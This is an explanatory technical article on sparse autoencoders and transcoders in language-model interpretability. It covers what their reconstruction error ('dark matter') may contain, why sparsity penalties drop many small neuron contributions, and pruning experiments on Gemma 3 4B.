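# Dense low-magnitude computation and the unexplained remainder of sparse dictionaries

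## What do sparse dictionaries leave out, and what does "dark matter" mean?

A large language model turns text into vectors of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these transformations in terms that a person can check. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands or millions. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as Polish surnames. The sum never matches the original vector exactly. Researchers often call the remainder "dark matter", but they use the name for several different things. Part of the remainder may come from computation that the model spreads across a great many contributions,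 each too small to stand out.

### Neurons and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token a transformer keeps a running vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of the network as two additions:

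x_mid = x_pre + (outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token's vector separately. Because each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

An MLP layer consists of thousands of nonlinear units called neurons. Neuron i computes one number from the incoming vector, its activation a_i(x), and scales a fixed output vector v_i by that number. Biases aside, the layer's output is the sum over all n neurons:

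MLP(x) = a_1(x)·v_1 + a_2(x)·v_2 + … + a_n(x)·v_n

Many recent models use a gated design, a_i = σ(g_i)·u_i, where g_i and u_i are two linear functions of x and σ is a fixed curve (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*). With the smooth curves commonly used for σ, a_i is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every term of the sum is present on every token, however small. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, one layer's sum has 10,240 terms.

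Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they are active in unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two independent features, each present with probability p, share the single number h = f_1 − f_2. A decoder takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the positive part of −h as the second. It recovers both exactly unless both are present at once, which happens with probability p² and makes them cancel. The decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% at p = 0.01 and zero at p = 0.5. This encoding therefore works for features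 that are mostly absent, which sparse dictionaries also assume.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have recently questioned how much neurons needed to be replaced with dictionary units. They find that a neuron's strongest activations are about as interpretable as those of a dictionary unit when positive and negative activations are treated separately. But they too find that neurons are polysemantic across their full range of activation.

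### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer vector z with few nonzero entries, and rebuilds x from it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form:

z(x) = σ(W_enc·(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

SAE(x) = W_dec·z(x) + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, which many papers call a feature. Its row of W_enc is the direction it reads, and its column of W_dec is the direction it writes. The function σ, which is different from the neuron's, enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry below a learned threshold. Training minimises the squared distance between x and SAE(x). Designs that don't fix the number of active latents in advance also add a penalty on active latents.

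A transcoder has nearly the same form and a different target. Dunefsky and colleagues train it on the input x of an MLP layer to predict that layer's output:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z(x) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of z)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and λ sets the weight of the activity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Transcoders were designed to make it easier to trace how one latent influences another across an MLP layer. An SAE direction usually combines a very large number of neurons, so tracing that influence means following all of those neurons' nonlinearities. A transcoder replaces those neurons with one wide, sparse layer. A model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers is called a replacement model. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer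 and all later ones.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs on a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum over only K active neurons, so the true output directions are known. The transcoder's output directions were closer to the true ones than the SAE's, with a 52.6% gain in average cosine similarity. This is encouraging for using transcoders to find sparse structure, but the comparison doesn't test for small contributions from most neurons at once, because the model's design rules them out.

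The dictionary error is the target minus the reconstruction, which is x − SAE(x) for an SAE and MLP(x) − TC(x) for a transcoder. An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs the accumulated output of every earlier layer, including attention, so its error can contain parts it failed to reconstruct from any of them. A transcoder's error concerns only one MLP layer. Much of the best evidence comes from SAEs on the residual stream, and applying those results to MLP layers requires further argument.

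### Measuring sparsity and error

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. One SAE that Engels and colleagues study has about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 62, so more than 99.9% of the dictionary is inactive on a typical token.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the variance of the target:

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

where y is the target, ŷ its reconstruction and ȳ the average target. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than always answering with the average.

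KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the original computation. It is the sum of p(t)·log(p(t)/q(t)) over every possible next token t, where p(t) is the token's original probability and q(t) is its probability with the reconstruction.

The two measures can rank two replacements differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers and passed their summed output through a trained linear map. This replacement had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a substantially higher FVU. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison was a little uneven, since they trained the linear map partly on KL and the transcoder loss above contains no such term, but it still shows that a large error by one measure need not be large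 by the other.

A dictionary can also have a near-perfect FVU while losing a good deal of low-magnitude content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports models in which up to 99.9% of the activation variance lies along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well almost regardless of how it handles the rest. In the paper's example, an SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside that direction.

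### Uses of the term "dark matter"

Chris Olah, of Anthropic's interpretability team, used "dark matter" in the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates* for features too rare to find. The team had trained an SAE whose 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Yet Claude, Anthropic's language model, can answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets intersect. Olah estimates there are at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks per neighbourhood. That suggests at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary held, each correspondingly rarer in the data. He makes the same argument about people, and adds that there may be many extremely sparse features for memorised text.

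In his analogy, dictionary learning is a telescope that first showed the brightest stars and now shows fainter ones, while most of the sky may stay out of reach. He leaves open whether much more efficient methods could change that. The estimate also assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model that stored a shop as a combination of more common features would need far fewer features overall. Anthropic presents the collection as informal, like thoughts a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

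Engels and colleagues (final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, April 2025) use "dark matter" for all the variance that a dictionary fails to explain, whatever the cause. This total includes the missing coffee shops. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can measure the total and test how much of the error a linear map from x predicts. In their survey, Shi and colleagues list two more quantities reported under the same name: the share of influence in a circuit graph that runs through nodes holding the dictionary error, and a count based on the prompts for which researchers found an explanation satisfying. These figures have different denominators, as Shi and colleagues point out, so one can't be used to estimate another.

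Dense low-magnitude computation is work done by the sum of many contributions that are each small and present on most tokens. In the formula for the MLP layer, these would be the hundreds or thousands of terms with small activations, if later layers depend on their sum. This idea is narrower than total unexplained variance and very different from Olah's. Few studies have examined such computation directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that they characterise only sparse, high-magnitude activations and offer no way to understand diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

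Proposals about dense structure in the residual stream differ on how many dimensions it occupies. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesise a component that occupies only a few dimensions, matters to the model's computation and does not suit a sparse description. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* makes a similar guess, describing content that is frequent, low in norm and multidimensional. Engels and colleagues instead allow for a dense part that does not fit in any low-dimensional subspace. This matters in practice because a narrow linear channel beside the dictionary could absorb a low-dimensional component but would miss most of a high-dimensional one.

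A dense *latent* is a dictionary unit that is active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that such latents serve functional roles in the model. The dictionary has captured whatever they represent, so it is not part of the unexplained remainder. Deng and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the dense component is a major source of these latents.

### Rare features against dense contributions

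A coffee-shop feature is absent from nearly every token and large on the few where it occurs, while a dense contribution is small and occurs on nearly every token. Average error cannot distinguish between them, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a dictionary misses 10,000 rare features, each of magnitude 10 and each present on one token in a million. About 1% of tokens then contain one of them and have a squared error of 100, while the other 99% have no error, so the average squared error is 1. Now suppose the dictionary instead misses 10,000 contributions of magnitude 0.01, with random signs and directions, all present on every token. The squared error now stays close to 1 from token to token, but its average is again 1, so the FVU is the same in both cases.

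If the error comes from rare features, it should shrink as the dictionary gets more latents and data, because the dictionary should learn those features, starting with the more common ones. If it comes from the dense population, each extra latent removes at most about one ten-thousandth of it. Putting the rare features back into the model should change its predictions on a few tokens, whereas putting the dense sum back should change them on nearly every token, if it changes them at all.

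The contrast is clearest when the dictionary misses a single feature. If it misses ten million features, each present on one token in a million, the average token contains ten of them. The error is then no longer confined to unusual text, though it still consists of a few large pieces per token rather than thousands of tiny ones. So an error that appears everywhere is not, by itself, evidence of dense computation.

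### Error that the dictionary introduces

Some of the error may correspond to nothing in the model. Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of n features with directions y_i and strengths w_i, plus a dense remainder, and that an SAE learns the m most common features imperfectly. Writing ŵ_i and ŷ_i for the SAE's versions, the error has three parts:

x − SAE(x) = Dense(x) + Σ_{i≤m} (w_i·y_i − ŵ_i·ŷ_i) + Σ_{i>m} w_i·y_i

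The last sum holds the features not yet learned, Olah's among them. The middle one is the introduced error. (The paper prints it with the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Shrinkage is a simple source of such error. A penalty on the size of feature activations pushes them below their proper values, so even a correctly identified feature is reconstructed too weakly. Newer designs reduce this problem, but Engels and colleagues still found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs, have a norm about 10% smaller than the original. Curved representations may be another source. A dictionary has to approximate a curve with several straight directions, which can leave some error, though Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone does not prove this error persists as dictionaries grow.

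Introduced error can look dense. If sixty latents are active on each token and each latent is slightly off, practically every token will have a modest error, even with no dense computation behind it. The Dense(x) term may not reflect computation either, since according to the paper it might be Gaussian noise. The decomposition as a whole is a hypothesis about residual-stream activations, and nobody has directly observed it in a trained model. It applies to transcoders only by analogy, with MLP(x) in place of x.

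We therefore need evidence on how much of the error comes from features the dictionary has not yet learned, from dense structure and from the dictionary's own mistakes, and on whether these shares are the same for an MLP layer's output as for the residual stream. We also need to test whether the model's predictions depend on the dense part, since noise would be just as dense.

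## Why would a sparse dictionary drop many small contributions?

In a sparse dictionary, the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity applies to each latent separately, so a thousand contributions can together account for much of the variance even though none reduces the error enough to justify its own latent. The arithmetic is simplest for an orthonormal dictionary, whose write directions v_i are orthogonal unit vectors.

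### The threshold

Let y be the vector to reconstruct and c_i its component along v_i, which is the size of contribution i on this token. Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other. If the directions span the space, the squared error therefore splits into one term per latent:

‖y − Σ z_i·v_i‖² = Σ (c_i − z_i)²

Engels and colleagues give the penalty for JumpReLU SAEs as λ times the number of active latents (an L0 penalty). Leaving latent i off then adds c_i² to the loss, while switching it on at z_i = c_i adds λ instead. The best dictionary switches the latent on only when c_i² is greater than λ, so every contribution smaller than √λ stays in the error, however many there are.

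With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per active feature, including a single contribution of size 3.2 lowers the squared error by about 10 and adds only 0.05 to the penalty. A thousand contributions of size 0.1 would also lower the squared error by 10 in total, but each would lower it by only 0.01 while adding 0.05 to the penalty. Including them all would add 50 to the penalty, so the optimum leaves them all out.

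In a TopK SAE, the threshold is the size of the k-th largest contribution, which varies from token to token. A contribution of the same size can therefore be kept on a token with few larger contributions and dropped on a token with many.

An L1 penalty adds λ times the activation z to the loss, as in the transcoder loss of Dunefsky and colleagues. For a positive contribution c, the loss is (c − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = c − λ/2, or at z = 0 if that value is negative. This rule, called a soft threshold, drops every contribution below λ/2 and introduces an error into the rest by shrinking each one by λ/2.

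Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, checked the predicted shrinkage on a real SAE with 24,576 latents that reconstructs the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ, so the threshold and the shrinkage both equal λ. The training settings imply a median λ of 2.32, which is close to the median error of 2.38 left along an active latent's own direction.

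With the same settings, λ is about 3% of an activation's distance from the average activation. If the dictionary were orthonormal, it would drop any contribution that makes up less than about 0.09% of the squared distance. Roughly 150 contributions just under that limit could account for the 14% of variance that this SAE leaves unexplained. But shrinkage also leaves about 0.09% of the squared distance unexplained for every active latent, so we can't tell from the size of the error whether it comes from dropped contributions or shrinkage.

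### Twenty large contributions and two thousand small ones

Suppose every token's vector is the sum of 20 contributions of size 1 and 2,000 of size 0.1, all in perpendicular directions and with signs that vary independently from token to token. The large ones hold a variance of 20 × 1² = 20, and the small ones hold 2,000 × 0.1² = 20. Give a TopK dictionary a perfect direction for each of the 2,020 contributions. (Latents can't be negative, so a real SAE would need a pair of opposite latents for each direction, but only one of the pair would be active at a time.)

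| Active latents (L0) | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 500 | 62% |
| 1,620 | 90% |

The first 20 latents explain half the variance, and the next 80 add two percentage points. The dictionary contains every direction it needs, but only a limited number of latents can be active at once. Someone looking only at L0 values between 20 and 100 might well conclude that the remaining variance was irreducible noise. This differs from the problem of the missing coffee shops in Olah's argument, which requires more latents in the dictionary.

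An L1 penalty gives almost the same result. The weakest L1 penalty that removes all the small contributions has a soft threshold of 0.1, so it also shrinks each large contribution from 1 to 0.9. This shrinkage adds 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 to an error of 20, or about 1% of the total.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar model to explain why latents that seem to represent reasoning often respond to cue words such as "wait". Its activation vector has one stable component of size a, for the cue, plus random variation of total variance b² spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. Each of these directions then has a standard deviation of b/√(k − 1). If b is 4 and the threshold is 0.5, then with 16 of these directions the standard deviation is 1 and most of the variation gets through. With 1,600 it is 0.1 and practically none does, although the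 total variance is the same. The cue survives in both cases as long as a exceeds the threshold. The paper presents this as a stylised analysis, not a full account of SAE training.

### What the example assumes

A TopK dictionary does worst when the small contributions are all the same size. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of always being 0.1 in size, their total variance is still 20, but the dictionary can pick out the largest ones on each token. It then explains about 56% of the variance at L0 = 50 and 62% at L0 = 100. At L0 = 50, the latent for each small direction is active on only 1.5% of tokens, so it would look like a sparse feature, even though the direction contributes to every token and the dictionary reconstructs only its largest contributions.

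Real transcoders may drop small contributions in a similar way. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that some transcoder latents read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median latent of this kind fires about a third as often as its neuron. This is consistent with a threshold that keeps the neuron's stronger activations and leaves the weaker ones to other latents or to the error. We can't tell from the firing rates alone where the weaker ones end up.

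Independence matters even more than equal sizes, because a sparse dictionary can easily learn tiny contributions that are strongly correlated. If the 2,000 signs never changed, the small contributions would add up to a constant vector, which the dictionary's bias would absorb without any active latent. If all 2,000 signs flipped together, the sum would always lie along one line, with a size of √2,000 × 0.1, or about 4.5. One pair of opposite latents would capture all of it, and 21 active latents would explain everything.

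Contributions that share a small subspace are an intermediate case. Suppose the 2,000 signs again vary independently, but all the output directions lie in the same ten dimensions. The sum has an average squared size of 20, or 2 per dimension. Ten more active latents capture it completely, so L0 = 30 is enough. If the output directions were spread over 1,000 dimensions instead, the average would be 0.02 per dimension, and the dictionary would again drop nearly all of the sum. The loss here depends on how many dimensions the sum occupies, not on how many neurons produce it.

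The forum commenter's guess about low-norm, multidimensional content rests on the same reasoning, though the commenter offered no experiment to support it. Learning such a subspace would not be worthwhile, because it takes several latents to cover and reduces the error only a little. For instance, an average squared size of 0.25 spread over ten dimensions gives 0.025 per dimension, which is below a penalty of 0.05 per active latent. The same 0.25 in one dimension would be well above the penalty. The main drawback is probably that the latents would have to be active on most tokens. They would take up little dictionary space, since ten dimensions need only twenty latents out of many thousands.

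Orthogonality is the least realistic assumption. The 10,240 neurons of a Gemma 3 4B layer write into a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their output directions must overlap. A real dictionary also has many more latents than dimensions, so its directions overlap too. The best activation for one latent then depends on which others are active, and the loss no longer splits into a separate term for each latent. Determining whether small contributions still drop out requires a more general argument.

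### Which patterns can stay in the error

Dorrell's theory offers a reason why a sparse dictionary with an L1 penalty would drop many small contributions. It describes what must be true of an optimal dictionary, without assuming that the directions are orthogonal or that a particular process generated the data.

Suppose the error contains a pattern s, with average zero and variance σ², along a direction u. A latent with write direction w could reduce the error by taking on a little of this pattern. The gain is proportional to σ² and to the alignment of the two directions, cos(w, u). But on tokens where the latent is off, adding the pattern would sometimes push its activation below zero, which is not allowed. The only remedy is to raise the latent's activation on every token. The bias can cancel the effect on the reconstruction, but the penalty on the extra activity remains. The pattern can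 stay in the error only if, for every latent,

−σ²·cos(w, u) lies between λ·min(s) and λ·max(s)

where the minimum and maximum run over the tokens on which that latent is off.

A contribution that is +a or −a at random, independently of the latents, has variance a², minimum −a and maximum a, so the condition becomes a·|cos(w, u)| ≤ λ. Any such contribution with a ≤ λ satisfies it, whatever its direction. This is the same soft threshold as in the orthonormal case (λ in Dorrell's convention), and it remains when directions overlap.

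In Dorrell's example of a pattern tied to an existing latent, a dictionary has a latent for "dog" and the error contains "labrador". Since every labrador is a dog, the labrador pattern has a single value on all tokens where the dog latent is off. The permitted interval shrinks to a point, and the condition fails for almost any direction. An optimal dictionary would therefore have to include some of the labrador direction in its dog latent. Dense contributions, by contrast, vary about as much when a given latent is off as when it is on, so they are good candidates for remaining in the error.

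Dorrell tested the condition on the GPT-2 SAE and on four smaller ones, with between 768 and 6,144 latents, all trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The test used about 65,000 tokens from each of several datasets. Dorrell computed the smallest λ that would satisfy the condition for every latent and each of the 50 directions in which the error varied most, then divided the largest of these values by the λ used in training. A ratio of at most 1 means the error is consistent with an optimal dictionary.

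On OpenWebText and English, French and German Wikipedia, the ratios were between 0.19 and 0.35 at every dictionary size. On code, they were between 1.0 and 1.9. Four latents in the full-size SAE exceeded the limit by only 1–5%, while the 768-latent SAE had 18 violations. All of them involved a direction running from indentation spaces to fragments of identifiers. Training on code would have favored learning that direction, but these SAEs were not trained on code.

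The test supports the theory's account of what a trained dictionary leaves out, at least for L1-trained SAEs on the residual stream. It is weaker evidence about dense computation, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and noise would also satisfy it. In addition, the 50 directions are those with the largest error, and small contributions spread over hundreds of dimensions would barely show up in any one of them.

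Dorrell also derives when adding a new latent would help, which shows that the simple threshold argument is incomplete. With an unlimited dictionary, a new latent can lower the loss as long as any token's error is larger than λ. In the earlier example, the small contributions on a token add up to a vector of size about 4.5. A single active latent pointing exactly along that vector would reconstruct the whole sum. In the limit, an optimal dictionary can have a separate latent for every data point. But 2,000 independent signs allow 2^2,000 different sums, so a latent made for one token would almost never fit another. Dense contributions stay in the error of practical dictionaries partly because there are far too many combinations for each to have its own latent.

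### A limit on the response to input changes

Sparsity also restricts a transcoder in a way that doesn't depend on any threshold for small contributions. A transcoder should match both the MLP layer's output on a given token and how that output responds to changes in the input. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, describes this response for small changes.

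Let e_i be the direction that latent i reads and d_i the direction it writes. If an input change δ is too small to switch any latent on or off, the transcoder's output changes by the sum of d_i·(e_i·δ) over the active latents. Its Jacobian is therefore

J_TC(x) = Σ d_i·e_iᵀ (over active latents only)

Each term is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to a single input direction and moves the output along a single line. The rank of the sum can't exceed the number of active latents. With 50 active latents, a small input change perpendicular to all 50 read directions has no effect on the transcoder's output. If the input space has a few thousand dimensions, such changes span all but at most 50 of them.

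The MLP layer has a similar sum with a term for every neuron. For a gated neuron with activation a = σ(g)·u, where w_g and w_u are the directions that determine g and u, the derivative is

∇a = σ′(g)·u·w_g + σ(g)·w_u

When u is zero, the neuron adds nothing to the output, but its derivative is σ(g)·w_u, which needn't be small. So a neuron can contribute almost nothing to the layer's output on a token and still affect how the layer would respond to a change in its input. With thousands of such terms, the rank of the layer's Jacobian can approach the full width of the residual stream.

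How much a sparse approximation loses depends on how evenly the layer's response is spread across directions, not on rank alone. If the layer responded equally strongly in 2,000 independent directions, the best matrix of rank 50 would capture only 2.5% of the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm and have a cosine similarity of about 0.16 with it. If 50 directions carried nearly all the response, that matrix would lose very little. Which case is closer has to be measured. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in late layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small set of the most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as a transcoder did.

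Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary responds to input changes as the original model does. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary Anthropic update by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, describes transcoders that broke addition into a lookup table, with separate latents for cases such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. A lookup table can give the right answer for every entry without reproducing the more general rule behind the answers. A dictionary that memorised individual data points would have the same flaw. Lindsey and colleagues report that their transcoders' Jacobian match appeared to worsen as the transcoders got larger.

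Lindsey and colleagues' alternative relaxes the rank limit by replacing an MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), in which each active unit applies a whole matrix to the input instead of writing along one direction. In the version they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, these matrices have ranks from 32 to 512, so a handful of active units can respond to hundreds of input directions. In a separate 18-layer model, MOLTs matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at the same L0, and they attribute the difference to rank. On the middle layer of Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

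Measuring sparsity by L0 favors MOLTs here, because it counts a rank-512 matrix as one active unit, just like a latent with a single write direction. In the Jacobian comparison, the two kinds of model had equal numbers of parameters, so extra parameters don't explain MOLTs' better match there. The reconstruction result suggests that at least part of what transcoders miss is structured computation that depends on the input in a learnable way, and that this computation is lost when forced through a few one-dimensional latents. It doesn't show that the missing part consists of small contributions from many neurons, because a MOLT could equally be recovering a few strong operations that each act on many dimensions.

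## How much of an MLP layer's work is spread over many small contributions?

The most direct test is to delete the small contributions and see how the layer's output and the model's predictions change. Researchers have done this with the neurons of several models, and the result depends heavily on what they replace the deleted part with.

### What the small activations could add up to

The activations of a neuron in a gated MLP layer typically have a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a mixture of Laplace distributions, whose tails fall off exponentially, fit the activations of one such neuron in Gemma 3 4B better than a bell curve did.

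That shape allows a rough estimate of what is at stake. Suppose all 10,240 neurons in a layer followed the same Laplace distribution. The most active fraction q of them would then hold this share of the total squared activation:

share = q·(1 + u + u²/2), where u = ln(1/q)

The 64 most active neurons would account for 12% of the total, the most active tenth for 60%, and the least active half for about 3%. On these assumptions, deleting thousands of neurons on every token would remove very little of the total, but deleting all except a few dozen would remove most of it.

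Real neurons' activations differ in scale, which concentrates the total in fewer neurons. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, the neurons' mean squared activations span four orders of magnitude. If a tenth of the neurons had activations ten times as large as the rest, the top 64 would account for 44% of the total instead of 12%. Squared activation is also only a proxy for what reaches the residual stream, where small contributions can cancel or reinforce each other. The arithmetic therefore shows only that the small terms could matter.

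### Keeping only the strongest neurons

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used thresholded neurons as a baseline for its transcoders, setting every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and varying the threshold. Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders substantially outperformed the best thresholding tradeoffs, on reconstruction error and sparsity as well as on automated interpretability scores. So a few strongly active neurons reproduce an MLP layer's output less accurately than a similar number of transcoder latents.

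However, using a single activation threshold for every layer may be an unfair way to choose neurons. In Qwen 3 models, the activation size needed to be among a layer's top few dozen neurons grows about tenfold from early to late layers, so one threshold would keep too few neurons in early layers or too many in late ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore keep the k most active neurons in each layer on each token, with k between 32 and 128.

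They treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. This doesn't change which neurons are kept, since the selection is by absolute size, but it makes sense because the two signs usually indicate unrelated inputs. When the gate g is large, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly g·u and its gradient is roughly u·w_g + g·w_u. If g and u are of similar size, the neuron responds mainly to the direction w_u + w_g when its activation is positive and to w_u − w_g when it is negative, and these directions are nearly perpendicular.

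Without any correction, the pruned Gemma 3 4B has a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than replacing the layer's output with its average. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the extreme FVU is due to Gemma 3's unusual normalisation step after each MLP layer. This step rescales its input to a standard size, so it could amplify a pruned sum that points in the wrong direction. This result alone therefore does not show that the small contributions are essential.

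Their remedy is a linear map on the pruned output y:

ŷ = W·y + b

W starts as the identity matrix and has 2,560 × 2,560 entries in this model, or about 6.6 million parameters per layer. A transcoder with 262,144 latents has about 1.3 billion parameters. They train the maps on web text to reduce both FVU and KL. Adding W brings KL below that of the transcoders, but FVU remains substantially higher. KL is also lower than the transcoders' in the other models they test.

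They then add two more terms. One is a skip connection, a second linear map from the layer's input that bypasses the neurons. The other is an additional rank-one term for each remaining neuron, active only when that neuron is. Both improve FVU but not KL. The main text describes this as closing some of the FVU gap with transcoders. The appendix ranks the transcoders' FVU between that of the linear map alone and that of the map with a skip connection, which suggests that the skip connection can close the whole gap.

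The success of the skip connection also suggests that some of the deleted part may be close to linear. If a neuron's gate g hardly varies, σ(g) is nearly constant, so the neuron's contribution σ(g)·u is close to a linear function of the input. Thousands of such contributions would add up to roughly one linear map. A skip connection can represent that map directly, whereas a sparse dictionary would need many active latents to approximate it.

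### What a trained map can replace

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. If so, much of the variance in small contributions may have little effect on next-token predictions. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't quite test it.

Let d be the sum of all the deleted contributions. Part of d may be predictable from the contributions that remain:

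d = A·y + c + r

where A is a matrix, c is a constant vector and r is the unpredictable rest. A trained map can set W to I + A and b to c, which restores everything except r. In the extreme case where r is zero, the replacement would be perfect even if the model depended on every one of the small contributions. The low KL therefore shows that the model can mostly do without r. It doesn't show that the model can do without d.

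The maps may do more than restore d. Because the training objective includes KL, a map can also learn to favour the parts of the output that affect predictions, or to compensate for errors in other layers. None of the paper's four variants is limited to a bias and a single scale factor per layer. A variant with only those parameters would help distinguish correcting for the normalisation step from replacing the missing computation.

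Another set of results avoids the uneven comparison between maps trained partly on KL and transcoders trained without it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained several kinds of transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 32 active latents and no KL term.

| Transcoder | FVU | KL relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.195 | – |
| Read directions start at those of neurons | 0.209 | 10% lower |
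| Latents can fire only when a parent neuron is strongly active | 0.221 | 11% lower |
| Directions pulled towards combinations of four neurons | 0.213 | 7% higher |

Two of the three alternatives reconstruct the layer's output less accurately but change the model's predictions less. These differences are small and have no error bars, but they support the view that explaining more variance doesn't always preserve predictions better, even without optimising for KL.

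Another limitation is that KL here is averaged over 128-token sequences of ordinary web text. Dense computation that mattered mainly for difficult arithmetic or very long documents would barely affect this average. The test is better at detecting small contributions that matter everywhere.

### Small neuron activations can be parts of large features

One latent can represent many small neuron activations that rise and fall together, as in the earlier example of signs that flip together. So activity across many neurons isn't necessarily dense computation.

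*Sparse Transformer* trains a dense layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate a sparse MLP layer, which has 8,192 neurons but allows only eight to be active on each token. The dense layer does this with a normalised error of 7.8%. Roughly 20 dense neurons account for about 80% of the dense layer's response to a given sparse neuron, and roughly 150 sparse neurons account for 80% of each dense neuron's activity.

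With eight sparse neurons active, up to 160 dense neurons could therefore share most of the computation. The original computation had only eight terms, but compressing the sparse layer into fewer neurons is enough to spread activity across a sizeable part of the dense layer. Someone who looked only at the dense layer might conclude that the computation was dense.

Word pairs are a similar case in a real model. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well units in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B detected 1,500 common pairs such as "social security". They measured AUC, the probability that a true occurrence gets a higher score than a near miss containing only one of the words. The best single neuron had an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer. Eight neurons together reached 0.98 to 0.99, and a single latent from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders reached 0.96 to 0.99.

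They also looked at the text that activated each selected unit most strongly. This text contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder latents, but almost never for the neurons. So the transcoder gathers a feature that the layer distributes over several neurons. But eight neurons are nearly enough, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of contributions that dense computation would involve. The benefit also depends on how the transcoder is trained. For a plain TopK transcoder on Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was only 2.6%.

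A different experiment suggests that reproducing an MLP layer's output doesn't require its original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated MLP layers of various widths to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the full 10,240 neurons had an FVU of 0.023, and 72.6% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it. A copy with 1,280 neurons had an FVU of 0.152, although fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it.

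Their standard transcoder, with 262,144 latents and 64 active at a time, has an FVU of 0.166 at layer 22. The small dense copy does about as well with less than 1% of the parameters. The comparison is loose because the layers are different, but it fits the earlier argument that limiting how many units can be active at once increases the error, however many there are to choose from. The dense copy also gives a rough upper bound on how many terms are needed, since 1,280 are enough to explain about 85% of the variance if all of them can be active.

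### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski use the term *neuron features* for latents that nearly copy a single neuron. A latent qualifies if its read and write directions each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding direction of the same neuron. In most of the 13 public transcoders they studied, these latents form a distinct cluster.

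Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for much of its activity. In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the latents are neuron features, and they produce 63.8% of all latent activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features are much less prominent in the early layers of most of these models, possibly because early neurons are more polysemantic.

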